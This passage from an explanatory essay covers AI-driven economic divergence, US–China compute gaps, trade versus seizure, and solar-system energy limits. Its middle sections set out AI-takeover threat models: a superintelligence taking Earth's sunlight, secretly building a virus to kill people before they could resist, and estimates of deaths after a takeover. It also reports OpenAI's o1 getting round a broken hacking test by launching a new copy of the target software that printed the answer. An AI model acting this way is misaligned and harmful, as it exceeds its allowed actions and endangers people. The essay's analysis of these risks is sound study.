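*change in H = mI + hH*

The numbers *a*, *d* and *h* describe how each gap changes on its own. Each is negative if copying and competition tend to close its gap, and *a* is positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *c* measures the extent to which better technology encourages wider use. *I* is the income gap, and *m* measures how strongly extra income increases hardware. If the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use, a further term limits *D*, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

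Suppose there is plenty of hardware, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, and the gaps in technology and deployment are equal. Each gap would shrink by about 20 percent a year on its own. If *b* and *c* are 0.1, each gap adds 10 percent a year to the other, so both shrink by only about 10 percent a year. If *b* and *c* are 0.3, both grow by about 10 percent a year. In general, the gaps widen if *bc* is greater than *ad*, or if *a + d* is greater than zero.

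Even when hardware is scarce, the follower may not catch up, because the leader can use its higher income to pay for more data centres. It can then use more AI, learn more and earn more. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens when *bm* is greater than *a(h + m)*. With *a* at −0.1, *h* at −0.2 and *b* at 0.9, the gap closes if *m* is 0.01 and widens if *m* is 0.1. Sytsma chose the range for *m* to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year. A shortage of data centres can therefore work against the follower if the leader is willing to spend on the scale of a war effort.

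### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The runs covered eight scenarios, combining a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with investment that responded quickly or slowly. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Heading back to parity | Widening, but less than 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
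|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

In every scenario, the gap closed in about 20 percent of runs. A longer head start made the initial gap larger but did not change this share, because the feedbacks determine whether the gap closes or widens. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap, depending on the scenario. Opening such a gap from parity in 20 years would require the leader to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In runs where the gap was widening but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

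Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-improving technology, meaning a positive *a*. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and 2 from learning through use. Runs with self-improving technology took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others usually took longer.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

These results depend heavily on how Sytsma drew *a*, so they don't establish a 50 percent chance that one bloc becomes a hundred times richer than another. Sytsma treated every value between −0.30 and 0.50 as equally likely, which made *a* positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. In this model a positive *a* always widens the gap, because *d* is always negative and *b* and *c* never are, so the choice of range ruled out convergence in those runs.

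The results of a different choice can be estimated from the number of runs with each outcome. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of these, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 percent. The table combines these percentages for different probabilities that a lead in AI will help to widen itself.

| Chance that a lead in AI feeds on itself | Share of runs with a 100-fold gap |
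|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (the range Sytsma used) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Even these figures depend on the ranges for the other numbers. Sytsma let *b* and *c* vary from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them down, and says that the results are not forecasts.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress currently doubles the useful output of AI chips every six months, a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year. Automating AI research might make software progress four times as fast, which would add 4.2 a year to the leader's rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances, which gives about 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the result would be 0.2.

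Another problem is that this calculation gives a constant speed at which the leader pulls away, while the model multiplies the existing gap by *a*, so the leader pulls away faster as the gap grows. The two speeds are equal only when *T* is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At ten times as good, the leader in the model pulls away 2.3 times as fast as the calculation supports. This makes extreme outcomes too common among the runs with a high *a*.

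The model is more useful for identifying signs of whether a lead will last. One is whether AI is speeding up AI research in the leading bloc by more than it helps the followers to copy, and another is the share of its income that the leader puts into data centres. The current size of the lead is less informative.

### What a follower can do late in the race

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that reacts only once the leader's income is five times its own. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to build more data centres. Under containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

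| Policy | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 67% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress sped up further AI progress, even strong denial usually failed. It worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, and when it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Without that feedback, strong denial nearly always worked, although this result is based on only about 80 runs.

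Denial, like the bargaining power Carvalho describes, requires control of something the leader needs. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines and China could withhold rare earth metals, but most lagging countries could take part only by joining a larger group. In the chip controls of 2026, by contrast, the leading country restricts the one behind.

The model leaves out trade in goods between the blocs, so it can't test Davidson's argument about German factories. If the leader needed the follower's factories, the follower would share in the growth and could learn from what it built. With trade in the model, the gap might close in more runs, though Sytsma notes that imports could also reduce the follower's incentive to develop its own technology.

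### The American lead in late 2026

The United States has far more computing power than China, but its AI models are only months ahead. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many Huawei chips would fill them. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The Chinese site should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

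Comparisons of whole countries show a somewhat smaller gap. Parrack (2026) puts the US lead over China in AI computing power at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack argues that the lead will matter more as AI improves, because each chip will do more of the work of a researcher, an employee or a soldier. The gap in spending is larger. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

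Yet Wang puts American models' lead over Chinese ones at only six to nine months. In testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood, a researcher at the America First Policy Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. An advantage of seven or nine to one in computing power has therefore not produced a runaway lead in models.

America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes the steady lag to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It argues that independent research would not produce so regular a lag. Distillation probably accounts for some of it, but Chinese companies also learn from published research and rent foreign chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), they had remote access to the equivalent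 of about a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site, and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

China also spreads its own technology. Most Chinese AI companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Luong (*Two Loops*, 2026) counts more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. She argues that wide use helps the companies improve their models, which attracts more users. Sytsma's model has the same feedback between deployment and technology, but in China's case it helps the follower. Lagging countries also benefit, because they can run a model a few months behind the best one without permission from the US government.

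A country seven months behind is about 1 percent poorer than the leader if output doubles every 30 years, but 128 times poorer if output doubles every month. Chinese companies' success in keeping up so far therefore shows that copying works at the present pace of progress, but not that it would work at Kokotajlo's pace.

American policy is also moving towards the kind of effort Davidson thought necessary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 the US government and AI companies acted against chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation at the same time. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would lose access, has called for tighter controls of this sort so that democracies hold a commanding lead by 2028. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead together in AI infrastructure.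 Such a coalition would resemble Davidson's bloc of the United States and its allies.

The controls could also loosen. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Without such sales, China will probably stay behind in chips for years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power and does not expect it to catch up by 2030. Huawei's shortage of high-speed memory should ease. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but that over the same period Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly three times to nine times.

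China's main advantage over the United States is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. The extra power would help little if China couldn't get enough chips to use it. But if AI software stopped improving quickly and the competition shifted to making robots, power and factories would matter more, and China could overtake the United States even after finishing second in AI.

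## Whether the stronger party trades or takes

If one country or bloc pulled far ahead, it could trade with everyone else, leave them alone or take what they have. Ricardo's theorem leaves out the option of taking, so it gives no reason to expect that a party strong enough to take things will pay for them.

### Comparing the payoffs

Suppose leaving the weaker party alone is worth zero to the stronger one. Trade is then worth the stronger party's share of the gains, minus the cost of dealing with the weaker party. Seizure is worth what the resources earn in the stronger party's hands, minus several costs. The weaker party may resist, and the fighting may damage the resources. Other trading partners may avoid a party that robs people. The stronger party's own property may also become less safe from rivals, because a legal order that permits one seizure may permit others.

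The table gives invented figures for the farming village whose fields would earn $5 million a year as a site for solar panels and computers. In one case, the stronger neighbour needs an occupying army to take the fields. In the other, it can take them with cheap drones without damaging anything.

| Millions of dollars a year | With an army | With cheap drones |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** |
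| **Leaving the village alone** | **0** | **0** |
| Income from the seized fields | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Resistance | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Damage | −1.0 | 0 |
| Business lost elsewhere | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Less protection for its own property | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Seizure, in total** | **−0.5** | **+2.3** |

Better weapons reduce the attacker's losses from resistance and damage. The other two kinds of loss depend on how third parties react, so they may be the only protection left to a village with a far more advanced neighbour.

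*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) bases a case for peace between humans and AI on the fact that trade can continue for years, whereas seizure happens once. In the paper's game, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets a payoff of 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each ordinary exchange, such as a vaccine formula for some computing time, gives each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack.

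The payoffs are only illustrative, and they leave out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but impatience can also make trade the worse choice however long it lasts. If a party values each exchange 0.1 percent less than the one before, all its future trade is worth only 3,000 to it. Trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per exchange. That limit is about 20 percent a year if the parties trade daily, but only 0.06 percent if they trade once a year.

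Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument, like Smith's, fails if energy limits what the AI can do. The AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power stations and let humans starve. The argument also fails for an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by attacking and has no use for human work.

### Ants and working animals

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away pests and looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that $5 a day would hire them. At the rate one species strips a carcass, they could carry off about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner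 at $35 an hour would work less than nine minutes for $5.

People can't get useful work from ants by force, because killing them yields only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace argues that trade fails because people can't tell ants what they want or offer to pay for it. An ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so the communication problem would not apply to them. Even a person with no useful skills could still trade by agreeing to move out of the way.

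However, people communicate with dogs and horses well enough to give them orders, without paying them in any ordinary sense. A shepherd feeds a sheepdog enough to keep it working, keeps whatever its work earns and decides which dogs will breed. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and still forced them to work. A shared language allows threats as well as offers, so it can lead to forced labour instead of trade.

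Grace also concedes that ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI will probably be able to do everything that humans do eventually. Partly in response to her, Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. This is the same calculation by which Adam lost his plot, but applied to people's bodies as well as their land.

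### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

The solar system holds so much energy and matter outside Earth that a powerful AI might not bother with the little that people use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected this hope in 2024. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. A very large number of such collectors in orbit is called a Dyson swarm. His argument has five premises, the last of which he leaves unstated:

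1. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap for it would cost the superintelligence that share of its income.
2. At least one superintelligence will want all the energy it can get.
3. It has no regard for anything on Earth.
4. People can't pay for the sunlight, because the superintelligence can use it to make more of what it wants than they can.
5. Taking the sunlight costs less than the sunlight is worth.

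If all five are true, the superintelligence takes the sunlight and Earth freezes. Yudkowsky compares asking it to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same share of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Nor will he pay the stranger $77 for a biscuit he could buy more cheaply elsewhere.

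Yudkowsky means this argument only as a reply to the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect Earth. It works against that claim, since being rich does not stop anyone from wanting more. He grants that a superintelligence that wanted people to live could easily keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

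He supports the second premise by pointing out that AI companies profit from ambitious systems. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would treat it as a failure and build another. He also describes a hacking test in which the software that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a way to launch a new copy of the software that printed the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task but is weak evidence that an AI would want the output of a whole star. But the premise requires only one such AI among many, provided the others don't stop it.

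In the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader in effect disputed the fifth premise, arguing that people would fight back, that norms and laws would stand in the way, and that other AIs would distrust one that had killed for resources. Other matter is almost as good as the atoms in human bodies, so an AI might gain even less from taking those atoms than it would lose through these reactions. Another reader answered that a superintelligence could secretly build a virus or microscopic machines that killed everyone before anyone could respond. This would prevent human resistance, but other AIs of similar strength could still react.

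### What it would cost to spare Earth

Yudkowsky's figure is correct for the light that reaches Earth at any given moment, but a simple swarm would have to give up far more. Earth and the collectors orbit at different speeds, so a gap between the collectors would soon stop lining up with Earth. The simplest solution is to keep collectors out of a whole ring in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the ring is as wide as Earth's diameter *d* and lies at Earth's distance *r* from the Sun, its share of the surrounding sphere is:

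*2πrd / 4πr² = d / 2r*

Earth is 12,742 kilometres in diameter and 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so this comes to about 4 in 100,000, or roughly 94,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

Collectors closer to the Sun would need to leave a wider gap, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth and light from its whole face has to get through. At Mercury's distance, the clear band would have to cover about 0.7 percent of the sphere. The table compares these losses, with Arnault's fortune included for scale.

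| What the swarm's owner gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run eight billion human bodies | 2 in a million billion | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Only the light that falls on Earth | 4.5 in ten billion | $77 |
| A clear ring at Earth's distance | 4 in 100,000 | $7 million |
| A clear band at Mercury's distance | 0.74 percent | $1.3 billion |

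A more elaborate swarm could bring the cost back down towards $77. Collectors could turn edge-on as they passed between the Sun and Earth, or a second set beyond Earth's orbit could catch the light that came through the gap and missed Earth. Both methods require extra construction, and somebody would have to maintain the swarm as collectors failed and drifted.

These costs arise only once the swarm is nearly complete. Long before then, rapid industrial growth could make Earth uninhabitable. If industry on Earth gave off waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the surface would warm by about 0.7°C. Energy use would reach that level, about 60 times today's, after only about six doublings. To spare people, a fast-growing AI economy would have to move most of its industry into space early, even if building on Earth were quicker.

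### How much regard would be enough

The third premise, that the AI has no regard for anything on Earth, matters most. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged it in 2023 in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI only a trillionth to a billionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by perhaps a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks AI systems might well have a similarly slight regard for humans. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

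Soares replied that he had not thought much about this question, but he thinks making an AI care slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI might also care about something similar to people instead of people themselves. Humans who decide to preserve nature might still redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer, and an AI could alter humanity just as drastically. They disagree mostly about the psychology of minds nobody has built yet, and neither has strong evidence for his view.

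Soares also argues that even leaving people alone might be risky for a superintelligence, because humans who had built one could build another that might threaten it. Carl Shulman answered in the same discussion that an AI could assign several AI guards to each person, which would take little energy compared with what that person's body already uses.

An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on humanity could spare the sunlight that falls on Earth, but not a permanent clear ring, which would take more than 40,000 times that share. It might look for a way to keep people alive that uses fewer resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that such an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software.

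Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85 percent chance that misaligned AIs that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He still expects around half of all people to die if AIs take over, partly because the takeover itself might be violent, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. A reader who found his reasoning sensible thought the chance that the AIs would care even slightly about humans was at most 10 to 15 percent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects people to fight back, so he thinks either relatively few would die or everyone would.

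A patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, since a month is about one part in 60 billion of the time the Sun has left. But an AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would lose about 0.4 percent of what it valued, and an AI in a race could lose much more. If industry doubled every month, an AI that waited a month would end up with half as much industry as a rival that didn't. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. People might therefore be safer under one secure AI that cared about them slightly than among several rival AIs that cared about them more.

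### What colonists bought and what they took

Yudkowsky also mentions the European colonisation of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than their land. This history fits his argument fairly well, though the colonists' behaviour depended on what they wanted.

Europeans who wanted furs mostly traded for them. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, traded goods such as kettles, cloth and guns for beaver pelts from Cree and other Indigenous trappers, and paid more where French traders competed for them. Attacking the trappers would have hurt the company's business, because it had few men of its own and they did not know the country.

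Where colonists wanted labour, they often used force. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish authorities in the Andes made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Overseers could easily watch miners and punish those who refused to work, which was much harder with trappers spread across thousands of kilometres of forest.

Settlers who wanted land did not need the people living on it. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models how settlers and Native nations chose between fighting and negotiating over land. The choice depends on the relative costs of the two, so a dispute is more likely to turn violent if one side acquires better weapons (*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, The American Conservative). Anderson and McChesney also emphasise the growth of the US Army. Settlers who fought in a local militia bore much of the cost themselves,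 but once a standing army fought instead, taxpayers elsewhere paid for it.

The US government bought most of the land it obtained from Native nations in the early nineteenth century and later took land by force. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) studies the terms of the treaties and concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the price of the land it bought. If a buyer could seize land at a cost of $1 an acre, it would have no selfish reason to pay more than that, even if the land were worth $10. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion, and Activism* (2020) also describes American dealings with Indigenous peoples as mainly coercive, even when both sides avoided war. A lagging country could similarly sign a contract to sell its ore at a price that reflected what it would cost the buyer to invade.

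Salib and Goldstein cite more encouraging evidence from India, where cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. Saumitra Jha, the economist who did this research, attributes the difference to medieval ports where Muslim merchants had overseas trading networks that their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. The Cree trappers' skills gave them similar protection. Land, minerals and sunlight offer no such protection, because a stronger party can use them without the owner's cooperation. So the resources that would earn a lagging country the most after its workers lose their customers are also the easiest to take.

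The comparison with colonial history fails in several ways. European diseases killed a large part of the Native population, which made conquest much easier. Settlers also had to live and farm on the land they took, while an advanced faction could put most of its industry in space, which would make seizing land less attractive. But colonists needed people to trap and mine, whereas an advanced faction could build robots to do both jobs. It would therefore have less reason to force people to work, but also less reason to keep them alive for trade.

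### Property law shared with the strong

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the law could protect people even after their work has lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among advanced robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves, he argues, people could live comfortably on their savings, even in a world they found very strange. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that humans have long used trade, contracts and treaties to keep the peace with strangers, who need only be similar enough to use the same methods.

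*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why the strong might keep to such a law for selfish reasons. If everyone is committed to siding with the victim, an attacker faces the combined strength of everyone else. A group that wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority in secret, and anyone it approaches might report it. If the group succeeds, it sets a precedent that could be used against its own members, as in Davidson's example, where the bloc of 51 people splits again.

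This could make the small size of the gain a reason to leave Earth alone. Suppose many AIs of similar strength could each raise their income by 4 parts in 100,000 by filling in the ring-shaped gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. If doing so increased each one's risk of later losing everything by more than 1 in 25,000, they would all be better off not doing it. In Yudkowsky's argument, the small size of the gain does not restrain a single AI. Among many AIs, even a slight fear of setting a precedent could outweigh the gain.

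The main objection is that AIs might not fear the precedent set by robbing humans. If there is a clear line between humans and AIs, the AIs can rob humans and still respect one another's property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* acknowledges this and recommends giving humans and AIs the same laws and encouraging a wide variety of robots and human–machine combinations, so that the line is not obvious. The protection also fails if one party is stronger than all the others combined, the outcome Davidson and Sytsma consider.

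American history shows how such a line can work. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) criticises the standard account of American growth, which credits abundant land and secure property rights but largely leaves out the dispossession of Indigenous nations. Settlers could rely on the courts to protect their titles against one another while their government took land from Indigenous nations. The Cherokee had a written constitution, farms and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government still forced most of them to move west in 1838, and thousands died.

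Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a stake in human law by letting them make contracts, own property and sue. They don't think a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would work, because the victim would have no court left to turn to. But courts could enforce small contracts, and the profits would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw these rights from AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous to humans, and they oppose giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves.

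This might work while AIs still need human workers or human courts. But Salib and Goldstein expect it to fail once human labour has no value and the useful resources have changed hands. Hanson's retirees have no labour to sell, so their protection would come from stronger parties' concern for their own property. That is why the line between humans and AIs matters so much.

People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how anyone could protect the property rights of dogs, which can't tell when a deal is unfair to them. Humans might be no better at judging a contract written by a superintelligence. The reader suggested a guaranteed income, so that people could recover from bad deals.

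A lagging population's property would be harder to single out if it were mixed with that of stronger parties. If a poor country held AI shares through the same investment funds as citizens of the leading country, seizing a whole fund would also hurt those citizens. But if records showed who owned each stake, a government could still confiscate only the foreigners' part, much as Western governments singled out Russia's reserves.

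## How much energy and matter the solar system holds

A faction that can build in space has less reason to seize a poor neighbour's fields, as long as space has room for everyone who wants to build there. The Sun gives off trillions of times as much energy as people use. But an industry that kept doubling could use all of it within decades, or within a few years if it doubled every month.

### The Sun, the planets and human energy use

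The Sun radiates about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, and 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of that reach Earth, according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Earth therefore receives about 9,000 times as much energy as people use, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. Even fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day.

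The planets contain plenty of matter, but most of it is hard to reach. The table takes planetary masses from the University of Rochester and estimates for the two belts from Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018). *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* derives those estimates from the belts' pull on the planets. The last column shows how long the Sun's entire energy output would take to lift all of a body's material out of its own gravity, assuming uniform density.

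| Body | Mass in kilograms | Mass in Earths | Time to take it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 1.90 × 10²⁷ | 318 | 170 years |
| Saturn | 5.68 × 10²⁶ | 95 | 18 years |
| Neptune | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 17 | 17 months |
| Uranus | 8.68 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 12 months |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 7 days |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 5 days |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 0.11 | 3.5 hours |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 0.055 | 80 minutes |
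| Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.02 | Under a minute |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.0004 | Under a second |

The four giant planets hold more than 99 percent of the planets' matter, but Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium. Builders who wanted metal and rock would probably start with Mercury, Mars and the belts, which together weigh less than a fifth as much as Earth. (The Sun weighs as much as 333,000 Earths, according to NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*, but mining it would be harder still.)

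### Why industry would overheat Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or a fusion reactor. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this would warm a planet. If *q* is waste heat as a share of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is:

*ΔT = 288 × (⁴√(1 + q) − 1)*

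The fourth root appears because a surface radiates much more heat as it gets hotter. *q* is now about 0.016 percent, which warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. If *q* reached 8.6 percent, Earth would warm by 6°C, and some ecological models show biodiversity collapsing worldwide at that level. At 72 percent, the warming would be 42°C, and Earth could lose much of its water. Balbi and Lingam think the formula probably understates the warming because it leaves out changes to the atmosphere.

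More efficient machines would not help for long. If they gave off a tenth as much waste heat, energy use could double only about three more times before reaching the same limit.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat because they use sunlight that already reaches Earth. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, which in this model is at most 30 percent of the power they collect. But they can't collect more light than falls on them, and covering the whole planet, including the oceans, with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27°C.

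Shades in orbit could offset more waste heat by blocking sunlight. Even if they blocked all sunlight, Earth could support only about 6,400 times today's energy use at its present temperature, and every crop would have to grow under lamps.

Several technology companies already plan to put AI data centres in orbit. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the main argument is that solar panels there get stronger and steadier sunlight, rather than concern about heat on Earth.

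### Forty-four doublings

The number of doublings from present energy use to the Sun's whole output is:

*log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44*

The table shows how long this would take at different speeds. The rows on warming assume all the industry is on Earth and runs on something other than sunlight.

| Energy use reaches | Multiple of 2025 use | Doublings | At 3% a year | Doubling yearly | Doubling monthly |
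|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C of warming | 550 | 9 | 210 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| 42°C of warming | 4,600 | 12 | 290 years | 12 years | 12 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,040 years | 44 years | 3.7 years |

Energy use has grown more slowly than any of these rates. According to the Energy Institute, it rose sixfold in the past 75 years, or about 2.4 percent a year, while the world economy grew 14-fold. At 2.4 percent a year, energy use would take nearly 1,300 years to match the Sun's total output.

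AI that could do all physical work might greatly speed this up. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively estimates that the number of robots building more robots would at first double about once a year. Forethought's summary of the essay puts later doubling times at days or weeks.

Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, reaches a similar figure for solar power on Earth. Allowing for factories and transport, he finds that it could double every ten days to a month. He starts from the time a solar panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, that time is ten days, and an economy running on such panels can't grow faster than they can replace themselves. Binder designs a very light system that lasts one year instead of 25, so it needs much less material. His figure is an upper limit on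 the speed of growth, and he thinks that chips, robots and other complex machines might hold the economy back more than energy does.

With growth this fast, resources can seem plentiful until shortly before they run out. Ten doublings before the limit, industry would be using only about a thousandth of the Sun's output. If its energy use doubled every month, it would be using all of that output ten months later. A second Sun would allow one more month of growth.

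### The plan to take Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sets out the best-known plan for collecting the Sun's whole output. Robots would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the power to mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines would turn it into mirrors and heat engines orbiting the Sun. These collectors would beam power back to Mercury, so the robots could mine faster and build more collectors. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

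The plan has five main assumptions:

- The robots start with one square kilometre of panels.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into launching material, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Turning the material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, the robots would finish mining Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

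The five-year delay has the largest effect on this result. At Mercury's distance, one square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into launching material. In a year, that can launch about a tonne of rock, enough to make roughly 135 square metres of new collectors. The collectors could therefore multiply very quickly if each one didn't take five years to start work. With the original assumptions, the simplified model used for the table gives 36 years instead of 31.

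| Assumption changed | Time to mine Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| 100 square kilometres of panels at the start | 31 years |
| A tenth as much power for launching | 59 years |
| Delay of one year | 10 years |
| Delay of one month | Under 2 years |

A one-month delay is probably unrealistic, since Mercury takes 88 days to go around the Sun and collectors would need time to reach their orbits.

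### Engineering doubts

An early objection was that it would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on taking Mercury apart. The writer Alex Knapp calculated this figure with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, according to Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a finished swarm would supply enough energy in about four hours to lift all of Mercury's material away.

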